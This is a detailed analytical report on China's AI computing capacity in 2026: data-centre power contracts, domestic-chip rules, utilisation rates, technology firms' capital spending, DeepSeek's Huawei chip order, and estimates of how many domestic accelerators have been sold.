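The last two rows come from a note by the bank Citi, which 中金在线's *花旗：中国移动(00941)计划今年交付1.5GW新AIDC产能 评级“买入* (2026) summarised in November. They add up to 5 GW by the end of 2027. The remaining 2 GW or more was either in service before 2026 or is due after 2027.

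The contracts also appear to be mainly for space and power, with customers supplying the accelerators. China Mobile reports its AI data centre orders in gigawatts but its AI computing orders in yuan (21 billion in the first half of 2026), which suggests they are separate products. The planned delivery of 1.5 GW is also far more power than the computing capacity China Mobile expected to add for itself in 2026 would need. An Ascend 910C draws 700 watts, and perhaps 1,400 with its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 GW could run about 1.1 million of them. China Mobile expected to add just over 48,000 petaflops, equal to about 64,000 910Cs, which would use about 90 megawatts, or 6% of the planned delivery.

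China Mobile's 2027 budget also looks too small to fill its new data centres with chips. Caixin reports that the company will build three gigawatt-class data centres that year, bringing its total to seven. Filling 3 GW with 910Cs at Jiashan's cost per chip would cost about 540 billion yuan, more than five times the 100 billion yuan it plans to spend on computing.

The 7 GW figure measures buildings and power supply. The tenants' accelerators will appear in the tenants' own accounts, so adding a chip estimate based on the 7 GW to the technology companies' fleets would count many accelerators twice.

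### Whose chips may go in

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025), while regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The order would have a wide reach if officials apply it everywhere, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. Reuters reviewed tenders and found that AI data centre projects had received more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021.

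The evidence for the ban comes from two unnamed sources, who did not identify the agency that issued the order and did not know whether it covered the whole country. The NDRC and the internet regulator did not respond to Reuters. One of the sources said that, as a result of the ban, a private company with state funding had suspended a project in a north-western province that was to use Nvidia chips.

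The 80% domestic share comes from the draft 2 trillion yuan plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026. It would apply to the new national network's core technology, including AI chips, according to The Next Web's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). This also comes from unnamed sources, and the reports don't specify whether the 80% would be a share of spending, chips or computing power, or whether it would apply to each site or to the whole network. A data centre that spent 15% of its equipment budget on Nvidia chips could satisfy an 80% rule based on spending but would break a complete ban. If both reports are accurate, either the later plan is looser or the ban covers fewer projects than its wording suggests.

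A year after the reported ban, Chinese developers were still planning projects that use Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan built around restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips. Some of the projects have local government backing, and others belong to universities or regional computing centres. This is good evidence that the ban does not stop every publicly supported buyer, but weaker evidence of how many chips these buyers have. The 23 billion yuan includes buildings and power systems, and it covers plans and signed contracts as well as finished sites. One site in Gansu expected thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived.

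These reports suggest that official pressure is strong but enforcement is uneven. Some accelerators in state-backed centres may not be Chinese, and the 23 billion yuan figure does not represent a stock of smuggled hardware.

### The power advantage

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, two thirds of it renewable. If all 7 GW of China Mobile's contracted capacity ran at full power all year, it would use about 61 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.6% of 2025's output. Individual sites can still face weak grid connections, but electricity generation does not limit the country's total data-centre capacity.

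Inner Mongolia sells green electricity to data centres for about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour. Data centres there can also cool their machines with outside air for nearly ten months a year, China Daily reports. Power usage effectiveness, a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, measures the overhead for cooling and other support. Chinese data centres averaged 1.5 in 2021, while the hub programme requires less than 1.2 in the west, according to Hanso. Going from 1.5 to 1.2 cuts the electricity bill by a fifth for the same computing.

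Cheap power saves little compared with the cost of the accelerators. At 1,400 watts, a 910C uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs 4,300 yuan at the Inner Mongolian price. If power cost twice as much in the east, moving the chip west would save 4,300 yuan a year. At Jiashan's price, the chip and its share of the building cost about 50,000 yuan a year, spread over five years. Leaving the chip idle for an extra 10% of the time would therefore waste 5,000 yuan a year, more than the entire saving on power.

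Domestic chips use up some of the advantage. By rated speed, a 910C needs 31% more electricity than an H100 to do the same arithmetic. At the 60% of H100 performance that DeepSeek measured, it needs about 67% more. To cancel out the extra cost, a local government would have to cut the price of power by 24% in the first case and 40% in the second. Some local governments, such as Jiujiang's, do subsidise electricity for computing. But at 0.35 yuan per kWh, the extra cost is only between 1,300 and 2,900 yuan a year for each H100's worth of work. Subsidies of that size help an operator's margins but are too small to decide which accelerator it buys.

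### How much capacity stands idle

A data centre's utilisation rate can measure different things. Suppose a site has servers in 70% of its racks, customers rent 80% of the accelerators in those servers, and the rented accelerators are computing 60% of the time. The operator could report a utilisation rate of 70%, 80% or 60%, although the site is using only about 34% of its potential computing capacity (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6).

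Published utilisation rates rarely come with a definition. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) puts the national rate for computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026 but doesn't explain what the percentage measures. The lowest figures are for three of the western districts and come from the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, as relayed by Hanso.

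| Rate | Date | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34–41% | May 2025 | Racks in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei | Hanso |
| 71.4% | June 2026 | Computing facilities nationwide | People's Daily |
| over 90% | June 2026 | China Mobile's resources in service | 张 |

The rows cover different machines and probably use different measures, so they do not show a rise from 34% to over 90%. The western figure counts racks, including those with ordinary servers and storage, so it cannot be applied directly to accelerators. It still falls well short of the government's 60% target for racks, set in a plan for 2021–23. The China Mobile figure excludes anything the company has not yet put into service.

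Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that China's "cloud utilization rate" is about 28%, compared with 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies that run their own data centres. The figure therefore reflects how much organisations rely on cloud services, and doesn't mean that 72% of China's cloud servers are idle.

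### Why sites stand idle

Much of the trouble began with local incentives, which rewarded building data centres even without customers. Schaefer describes local governments rushing to meet digital targets, often without checking the grid, the supply of renewable power or actual demand. Hanso cites reporting by *MIT Technology Review* that struggling property investors moved money into data centres while local officials exploited the system to get subsidies.

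Organisations that insist on their own machines add to the waste. Each small site needs enough accelerators for its busiest hour, so some sit idle the rest of the time. A large cloud company can use chips that one customer doesn't need at the moment to run another's work. The small sites also compete with large cloud companies for the same scarce chips.

Software is another barrier, because programs written for Nvidia's chips don't run unchanged on Huawei's, and centres in different provinces may use different operating systems and scheduling tools. The Beijing association found that western centres could not run some of the jobs eastern users sent them. In some cases the job needed accelerators and the centre had only ordinary processors.

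Distance also matters, though more for cost than for delay. China Mobile is building a network meant to reach any part of the country within 20 milliseconds, roughly the time an H100 takes to produce one token in the earlier example. Few chatbot users would notice that delay. But a private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan a month and can make up 75% of the total cost of some computing tasks, according to Hanso. The same money would pay for a month's electricity for about 450 Ascend 910Cs in Inner Mongolia. A customer with a hundred chips and a lot of data to move would therefore spend more on the line than it saved on cheap western power. Many western sites now store data instead of running computing tasks, and analysts have nicknamed the programme "East Data, West Storage".

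### Debt and jobs in Guizhou

Guizhou, a province in the south-west, shows why local governments keep building data centres anyway. It has dozens, including Huawei's largest and one belonging to Apple. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) reports that residents of Gui'an said the centres had brought roads, trade and nearby jobs, but also notes that China tightly controls dissent, especially over central government policy.

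The province's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. Researchers at DSET, a Taiwanese think tank, take this as a sign that data centres bring heavy investment in land and equipment but do little for local incomes. Data centres employ few people once they are built, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because many other things affect a province's wages.

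Guizhou also has one of the heaviest debt burdens in China. In 2024 it ranked 30th among the provinces for debt relative to revenue and 27th for debt relative to economic output, where a higher number means a heavier burden. The Straits Times attributes this to massive infrastructure spending and incentives for data centre builders, but does not say how much each contributed. The debt leaves the province little money to support data centres that attract no customers, and Gui'an was among the districts where only 34–41% of racks were in use in 2025.

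### Pooling and tighter control of building

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) responds by controlling where new centres go and by finding work for existing ones. It directs officials to "coordinate the layout and orderly construction of computing infrastructure", which Schaefer interprets as the central government taking back control over siting. The phrase sets no numerical limit, so its effect depends on which projects planners refuse. Zhongwei has made a more concrete change to its incentives, rewarding builders only after they have found clients and installed equipment, which discourages them from putting up empty buildings.

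The main remedy for existing sites is to pool them through a national system that finds idle machines and sends work to them. MIIT announced in September 2026 that it could monitor computing capacity nationwide. More than 70 transmission corridors now connect the hubs with major regions. The plan also promotes public cloud services, government purchases of computing, and leasing. For small firms, officials are testing "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks". Vouchers similarly make idle capacity cheaper to try by covering part of a firm's rental bill with public money.

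Pooling suits small, separate jobs, such as answering chatbot queries with a model that already runs on the local chips. It cannot turn many scattered sites into one large training cluster. Each optical channel in the new corridors carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, while a single H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips. Even many such channels together fall far short of what thousands of chips need to train a model together. Pooling also does not remove the need to adapt software to each type of chip.

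### Whether demand in 2026 has solved the problem

Demand has largely caught up with capacity at well-connected centres with modern accelerators. China Mobile's revenue from AI data centres rose 486% in the first half of 2026, and its revenue from AI computing services rose 130%. The company told investors in August that demand for computing exceeded supply. The 5 GW of new contracts supports that claim better than the utilisation rate does, because customers had to sign for the capacity, while the company has an interest in reporting high utilisation.

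The evidence for weaker sites is much less encouraging. People's Daily still described regional development as "markedly uneven" in October 2026 and noted several obstacles to sharing computing between regions. MIIT still lists better utilisation among its next tasks. Towns and counties have newly begun competing to build data centres, which some experts told Chen could again produce too many. A shortage and a surplus can coexist because a developer that needs 10,000 linked accelerators near Shanghai has no use for half-empty racks of ordinary servers in Gansu.

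The size of the surplus is uncertain because the 71.4% utilisation rate covers computing facilities of every kind, not just AI accelerators. If the rate applied to accelerators, about 625 EFLOPS of the official capacity would have been idle in June 2026, the equivalent of 630,000 H100s. Some idle capacity is normal, since no large fleet runs at 100% and operators keep spare machines for repairs and busy hours. It is therefore better to count all installed chips towards China's capacity, without subtracting the 625 EFLOPS, and to treat utilisation separately.

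## What the large technology firms spend and build

Alibaba and Tencent's combined capital expenditure is about six times what the three state carriers spend on computing. The two firms spent 252 billion yuan ($37 billion) from April to September 2026, while the carriers spent roughly 40 billion yuan on computing in the first half of the year. Company accounts are some of the best evidence of how fast China is adding accelerators, because listed firms have to publish them every quarter. But the accounts are in yuan, and estimating the number of chips from them requires several assumptions.

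### Capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has the clearest spending record. It spent 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, slightly more than the 76.8 billion it spent in 2024, according to its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). In 2026 it spent 31.9 billion in the first quarter and 52.8 billion in the second, according to its *Announcement of the Results for the Three and Six Months Ended* (2026), and 81.4 billion in the third, according to its third-quarter results. The nine-month total of 166.2 billion is more than twice the figure for all of 2025.

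Tencent's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 527% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate that made headlines in November. The rate exaggerates the change because Tencent had spent unusually little in the third quarter of 2025, only 13 billion yuan. Its spending was about four times its quarterly average for 2025.

Alibaba's financial year ends in March, so its calendar-year totals must be added up from quarterly figures. It spent 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). Its finance chief, Toby Xu, put AI and cloud investment at about 120 billion yuan over the four quarters to September 2025 (Alibaba, 2025). Alibaba therefore spent about as much in those two quarters of 2026 as it had in the four quarters to September 2025.

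ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and publishes no accounts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it had a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, after about 150 billion in 2025. Tencent's spending has more than doubled since then, so the plan is weak evidence of what ByteDance has actually spent. Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, reported capital expenditure of about 8 billion yuan in 2024, a tenth of Tencent's. Even if Baidu's spending has tripled since then, it would add little to the total.

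| Company | Period | Billion yuan | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | October 2024 to September 2025 | about 120 | AI and cloud infrastructure |
| Alibaba | April to September 2026 | 118.2 | All capital expenditure |
| Tencent | 2025 | 79.2 | Computers, software, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property other than media content |
| Tencent | January to September 2026 | 166.2 | Same as for 2025 |
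| ByteDance | 2025 | about 150 | AI infrastructure, from a press report |
| ByteDance | 2026 | 160 | Preliminary plan from December 2025, with about 85 for AI processors |
| Baidu | 2024 | about 8 | All capital expenditure |

The rows cover different periods and should not be added up. At their pace from April to September, Alibaba and Tencent alone would spend about 505 billion yuan a year. That is 63% of the annual spending implied by the NDRC's forecast of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks, and ByteDance's plan would raise the share to 83%. That would leave little for the carriers, local governments and everyone else. Either the forecast is too low, or much of the companies' spending falls outside it, such as spending on offices or on machines abroad.

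China's large technology firms still spend far less than their American counterparts. Alibaba and Tencent together spent about $6 billion a month, while Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft averaged a combined $57 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026.

### How long the firms can keep paying

Both companies now spend more than their businesses bring in. Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after investment, was minus 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter. 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to cloud infrastructure. In the September quarter, free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan. The company sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI.

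Tencent had 107 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026, it had 14 billion yuan more debt than cash. Computing accounts for only part of the change, because Tencent also spends cash on dividends and share purchases. But its capital expenditure in the third quarter exceeded its profit of 65 billion yuan for the quarter.

Tencent's managers told investors that capital spending would stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), expects the company's spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, with positive cash flow after that.

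Alibaba's long-term plan is less certain. In early 2025 it promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan over three years, but at its April to September 2026 rate it would spend that much in about 19 months. In November 2025 Wu called the plan a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. A year later, after the new US rule on remote access, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term targets for both computing power and investment.

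### From spending to chips

The basic calculation multiplies capital expenditure by the share spent on AI servers, then divides by the cost of one accelerator, including its portion of the server and network. This gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by the chip's H100e value gives the computing power.

No Chinese firm publishes the share of its capital expenditure that goes to AI hardware. Tencent's total includes offices, land and software, and Alibaba is buying more ordinary processors because AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need them as well as accelerators. ByteDance plans to spend 85 billion of its 160 billion yuan, or 53%, on AI processors. Counting the servers around them would raise that share somewhat.

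Prices are also hard to find, because large buyers negotiate their own. The 125,000 to 250,000 yuan per Ascend 910C at China Mobile's Jiashan centre includes the building, so the chip with its server should cost less.

This example uses the 81.4 billion yuan that Tencent spent in the third quarter of 2026. It assumes that 60% (48.9 billion yuan) went to AI servers and that all the chips were 910Cs, at 0.76 H100e each. The last column compares the result with the growth in the whole country's capacity that quarter, which was 407 EFLOPS (about 412,000 H100e) according to MIIT's figures.

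| Assumed cost per accelerator (yuan) | Chips | H100e | Share of national growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 489,000 | 371,000 | 90% |
| 150,000 | 326,000 | 248,000 | 60% |
| 200,000 | 244,000 | 186,000 | 45% |
| 250,000 | 195,000 | 149,000 | 36% |

The estimate varies by a factor of 2.5 across a plausible range of prices. The top row is hard to believe because it would mean Tencent alone installed nine tenths of all the new AI capacity in China. The lower rows are possible but still high, given that Alibaba and ByteDance were buying too. Tencent probably spent some of the money on machines that were not yet running in September or are outside China.

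Other assumptions matter nearly as much. At 200,000 yuan per chip, lowering the server share from 60% to 40% cuts the estimated number of chips from 244,000 to 163,000. If Tencent had bought Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, at about 0.5 H100e, the same number of chips would provide a third less computing power by this measure. An estimate based on spending alone should therefore be a range, with a high end several times the low end.

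Rising prices also make spending grow faster than the number of chips. Alibaba attributed its 60% rise in capital spending in the September quarter partly to more expensive chip components, along with faster expansion, demand for ordinary processors and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). If prices had risen by 20%, the 60% rise in spending would have bought only 33% more equipment. Tencent's president, Martin Lau (Liu Chiping), described equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 as high and said he expects them to be much lower in 2028, according to 郑's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). Firms could therefore spend less that year and still buy as many new chips.

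### The lag between paying and running

Neither Tencent's booked capital expenditure nor its cash payments are a reliable record of accelerator deliveries. A company can pay for accelerators months before they arrive, or receive them before it pays. Tencent booked 81.4 billion yuan of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 and paid 65.1 billion. In the last quarter of 2025, it booked 19.6 billion and paid 22.4 billion.

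Prepayments have grown as firms rush to buy equipment. 韦 (2026), in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流*, links Tencent's weaker free cash flow to large advance payments for computing. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said these payments had been abnormally high in the second and third quarters and would decline now that the company has long-term contracts. Tencent's cash outflow in those quarters therefore included payments for machines it had not yet received.

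Depreciation gives a rough check on how much equipment is in use. Firms start to depreciate a machine, spreading its cost over its working life, once it is ready to run. Tencent's quarterly depreciation of property and equipment rose from 7.9 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 12 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If equipment lasts five years, or 20 quarters, that increase of 4.1 billion a quarter corresponds to about 82 billion yuan of additional equipment in service, about half of the 166 billion yuan Tencent booked over those nine months.

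Idle hardware explains at most part of the missing half. Servers that started up in September barely affect the quarter's depreciation, and land and software appear on other lines of the accounts. New machines that replace old ones also leave the total unchanged. Even so, the check supports a lag of at least several months between spending and operation, so adding all the chips implied by the third quarter's spending to China's running capacity at the end of September would be a mistake.

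### Owning, leasing and renting

How a firm obtains its capacity determines where the chips appear in company accounts. It can build its own data centre and fill it with its own servers, or put its servers in space leased from an operator such as GDS or VNET, two listed Chinese companies that provide buildings, power and cooling. China Mobile leases out much of its 7 GW in a similar way. A firm can also rent accelerators by the hour or the year from a cloud company and own no hardware.

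A firm's reported capital expenditure depends on how much it owns, even when the number of accelerators in the country is the same. If 10,000 accelerators cost 2 billion yuan with their servers, and the building costs 500 million, a firm that owns everything reports 2.5 billion yuan. A firm that leases the space reports 2 billion, and the building's operator reports the other 500 million. A firm that rents the accelerators from a cloud company reports no capital expenditure for them, although it may use them around the clock.

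Comparing companies by capital expenditure understates the spending of those that rent their buildings. Long leases are partly visible elsewhere in the accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent recorded 1.7 billion yuan of depreciation on leased assets of all kinds, compared with 12 billion on property and equipment it owns. Contracts that accountants class as services, which may include hosting or cloud computing, appear only as running costs.

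The safest way to estimate a national total is to count each accelerator once, under its owner. With this method, GDS and VNET's spending on buildings adds no chips, and neither does model developers' spending on cloud services. Alibaba says that AI laboratories' training and inference contribute to its cloud growth, so some of the chips those laboratories describe as their computing power are already in Alibaba's fleet.

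### DeepSeek and the other model developers

Most of China's independent model developers are far too small to buy hardware on the scale of Tencent. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) report in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round. That is about 24 billion yuan, less than half of what Alibaba spends in a quarter. Meituan, which has a large food delivery business to draw on, said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. It did not name them, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer from the chips' small memory that they were probably Ascend 910B-class, a generation older than the 910C.

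Press reports describe a DeepSeek order for 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a planned site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei rates the 950 series at about 1,000 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, about half the H100's 1,979, so the order equals about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is about 3% of China's official AI capacity in September 2026.

A remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, allows a second estimate of the order's computing power. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, equivalent to some 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. If these were B200s, at 2.28 H100e each, each Huawei chip would be worth 0.57 H100e, and the 160,000 in the order about 91,000 H100e. This is close enough to the first estimate to trust the rough magnitude. The order would also be ten times as large as DeepSeek's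 allotment.

The project's 160,000 chips are too few to make it "gigawatt-scale", the term Gerke uses for it in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 1,440 watts per chip, including its share of the rest of the system. At that rate, 160,000 chips would need 230 megawatts, or about 276 megawatts with cooling and other overhead at a site that just meets the western hubs' efficiency limit of 1.2.

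CloudMatrix 384 uses the older 910C, and the 950DT may need more power. But to reach a gigawatt with the same overhead, either each chip and its share of the system would have to draw 5,200 watts, 3.6 times the estimate, or the site would have to hold about 580,000 chips. "Gigawatt" most likely refers to the planned size of the whole site after later phases, or to its power connection. Calculating the number of chips from a gigawatt would overstate the known order more than threefold.

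The cost raises a further doubt. At Jiashan's price per chip, 160,000 chips would cost between 20 billion and 40 billion yuan ($2.9–5.9 billion). DeepSeek took its first money from institutional investors only in July 2026, and Bloomberg reported that month that the company had paused a planned second round after the leak. DeepSeek may pay in stages as the chips arrive, or a data centre operator or cloud company may own part of the site, in which case some of the spending would appear in that firm's accounts.

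The 160,000 chips DeepSeek ordered belong in a forecast for 2027 or later, not in China's present capacity. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for release in late 2026, so it cannot have delivered many by early December. If it supplied 20,000 a quarter, the order would take two years to fill. After delivery, engineers still have to install the machines, connect them and bring them up to full power. Huawei's own sales figures will include the chips as they ship, so adding DeepSeek's order to an estimate of Huawei's output would count them twice.

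If the whole order reaches one site, it will matter more than its 3% share suggests. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 class, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek alone would own more than that.

### What drives the purchases

User demand explains much of the spending. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the year to the September quarter, and its revenue from AI products has at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row. Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, earned more than five times as much in the third quarter as in the second. Wu expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years.

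Some of this demand, however, costs the companies more than it earns. Alibaba's AI laboratory and applications division lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on 4.4 billion of revenue, partly because more people used its Qwen chatbot and each answer takes computing power. Heavy use of a cheap or free product gives a firm reason to buy accelerators, but it is a less dependable source of demand than paying customers, because a firm under financial pressure can limit that use.

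Chip scarcity may have held spending down in 2025. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025 fell 24% from a year earlier. Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025) reports that the company expected to miss its spending guidance for the year but said it had enough GPUs. Executives have an interest in reassuring investors about supply, so a lack of chips to buy remains a possible explanation for the drop. In 2026 scarcity pushed spending up, as firms paid in advance and signed long contracts. ByteDance agreed to buy $7 billion of memory from CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, and Tencent has a long-term deal with the same supplier.

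By November 2026 chip supply was again limiting the firms' plans. Lau said that Chinese companies had less access to advanced computing, whether they rented it or built it abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result. Alibaba's cloud growth had just risen from 45% to 53%, but Wu forecast only 30–45% for the following year, citing the new export rules and uncertain supply.

Official pressure to buy domestic chips is the hardest influence to isolate, because US export controls also push firms toward domestic chips. iTiger's *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push* reports that Chinese authorities raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and then urged technology companies to stop using it. Such pressure affects a firm's choice of chips more directly than its total spending.

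The firms may need little persuading to use domestic chips for inference. Mitchell said that these chips already run efficient models well and produce far more text than Tencent had thought possible a year earlier, and Alibaba is counting on accelerators from its own chip unit, T-Head, to ease its costs from 2027. For training, however, Lau concedes that the restrictions slow Tencent now, though he expects Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually. This suggests that Tencent would still buy foreign chips for training if both governments let it.

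## Counting the accelerators made by Chinese designers

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers had sold about 904,000 H100e of accelerators by April 2026, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. With later sales, the total reaches about 1.3 million at the end of June and perhaps 1.65 million at the end of November. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the April total, so most of the uncertainty comes from how one counts and rates its chips.

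### The makers

The table lists ChinaTalk's estimates of total sales beside the market research firm IDC's figures for shipments in 2025 alone, published in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). ChinaTalk's figures for most of the smaller makers stop around June 2025. Dividing total H100e by the number of chips gives the H100e per chip.

| Maker | Main AI product | Chips sold | H100e | H100e per chip | IDC: shipped in 2025 |
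|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 | 812,000 (all Ascends) |
| Huawei | Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 201,800 | 0.34 | |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 | 265,000 |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | DCU series | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 | about 83,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | P800 | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 | 116,000 |
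| Enflame | S60 | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 | |
| Iluvatar | Tiangai series | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 | about 50,000 |
| MetaX | C500 series | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 | about 66,000 |
| Moore Threads | MTT S series | 25,000 | 3,800 | 0.15 | |
| Biren | BR106 | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 | |
| Total | | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 0.37 | 1.65 million |

Huawei made 51% of these chips but provided 77% of their computing power, because one 910C has about as much as five of T-Head's chips. Errors in the estimates for the smaller makers therefore have little effect on total computing power. IDC's figure for MetaX in 2025 is far above ChinaTalk's total for the company. But even if the five smallest makers had each sold three times as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates, the total would rise by only 73,000 H100e.

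The largest makers are partly their own customers. T-Head supplies Alibaba's data centres and Kunlunxin supplies Baidu's. Huawei runs a cloud service on its Ascend chips, which grew from 321 to 1,714 customers in the year to August 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Those customers include banks and state-owned companies. Large technology firms have placed big orders for Huawei's newer 950PR, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Iluvatar sells to ByteDance.

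State support comes mostly through purchasing. Khaleej Times reports that many of the AI computing centres that local governments built in 2025 had implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips. Direct public ownership is clearest at Cambricon and Hygon. Both grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and have shareholders linked to it. Huawei has no outside shareholders.

### What the Ascend chips can do

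The next table compares four Ascend chips with three of Nvidia's. Speeds are for 8-bit numbers. The 910B's speed comes from ChinaTalk's conversion, and the 910C's is based on the assumption that the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 670 | 0.34 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,504 | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 |
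| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.27 | 288 | 8.0 |

By this measure the 950 series is a third slower than the 910C it follows, although Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip. This is partly because the 950 has smaller dies. Both chips have two logic dies, but Huawei cut the area of each from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The 950 also handles 4-bit numbers, at 2,000 TFLOP/s, which H100e does not include. A company that serves its models at 4 bits would therefore get more from a 950 than its figure in the table would imply.

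The comparison with Nvidia also depends on numerical precision. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as a 950 at 4 bits and 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits, but its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's.

### Why Huawei made two versions of the 950

The 950PR and 950DT contain the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei designed the PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt, and the DT for decode, in which it generates the answer. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic speed because the model can handle all the tokens of a prompt together, as it does in training. Decode depends mainly on memory speed.

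Suppose a 950 holds a model of 64 billion parameters at one byte each. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.13 milliseconds at the chip's rated speed. Reading all the weights once takes 40 milliseconds on the PR and 16 on the DT. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, both chips need about half a second of arithmetic, and the DT's faster memory makes almost no difference. If the model then writes 500 tokens for a single user, the chip must read the weights 500 times, which takes 20 seconds on the PR and 8 on the DT. When a chip serves many users at once, they share each reading of the weights, but the DT keeps its advantage.

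The split also saves scarce memory. Epoch AI infers that the PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper memory common in phones, based on the chip's low memory speed and what appears to be a photograph of it. Huawei can then keep its limited HBM for the DT, where speed matters most.

Prices reflect the difference. Huawei's quotes for the PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 (金角财经, *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*, 2026). The DT costs more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000), up 20–50% in two months (China Economic Review, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits*, 2026). A billion yuan buys about 12,500 PRs (6,300 H100e) or 4,000 DTs (2,000 H100e), so converting a firm's spending into computing power requires knowing which version it bought. At the September price, DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 DTs would cost at least 40 billion yuan, excluding servers and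 buildings.

### Bringing the count up to date

ChinaTalk's Huawei figures seem to stop around the end of 2025, since they include no 950PRs, which Huawei was mass-producing in the first quarter of 2026. IDC counts 812,000 Ascends for 2025. Subtracting those from ChinaTalk's 1.25 million leaves about 440,000 for 2024, which is plausible for the first year of production.

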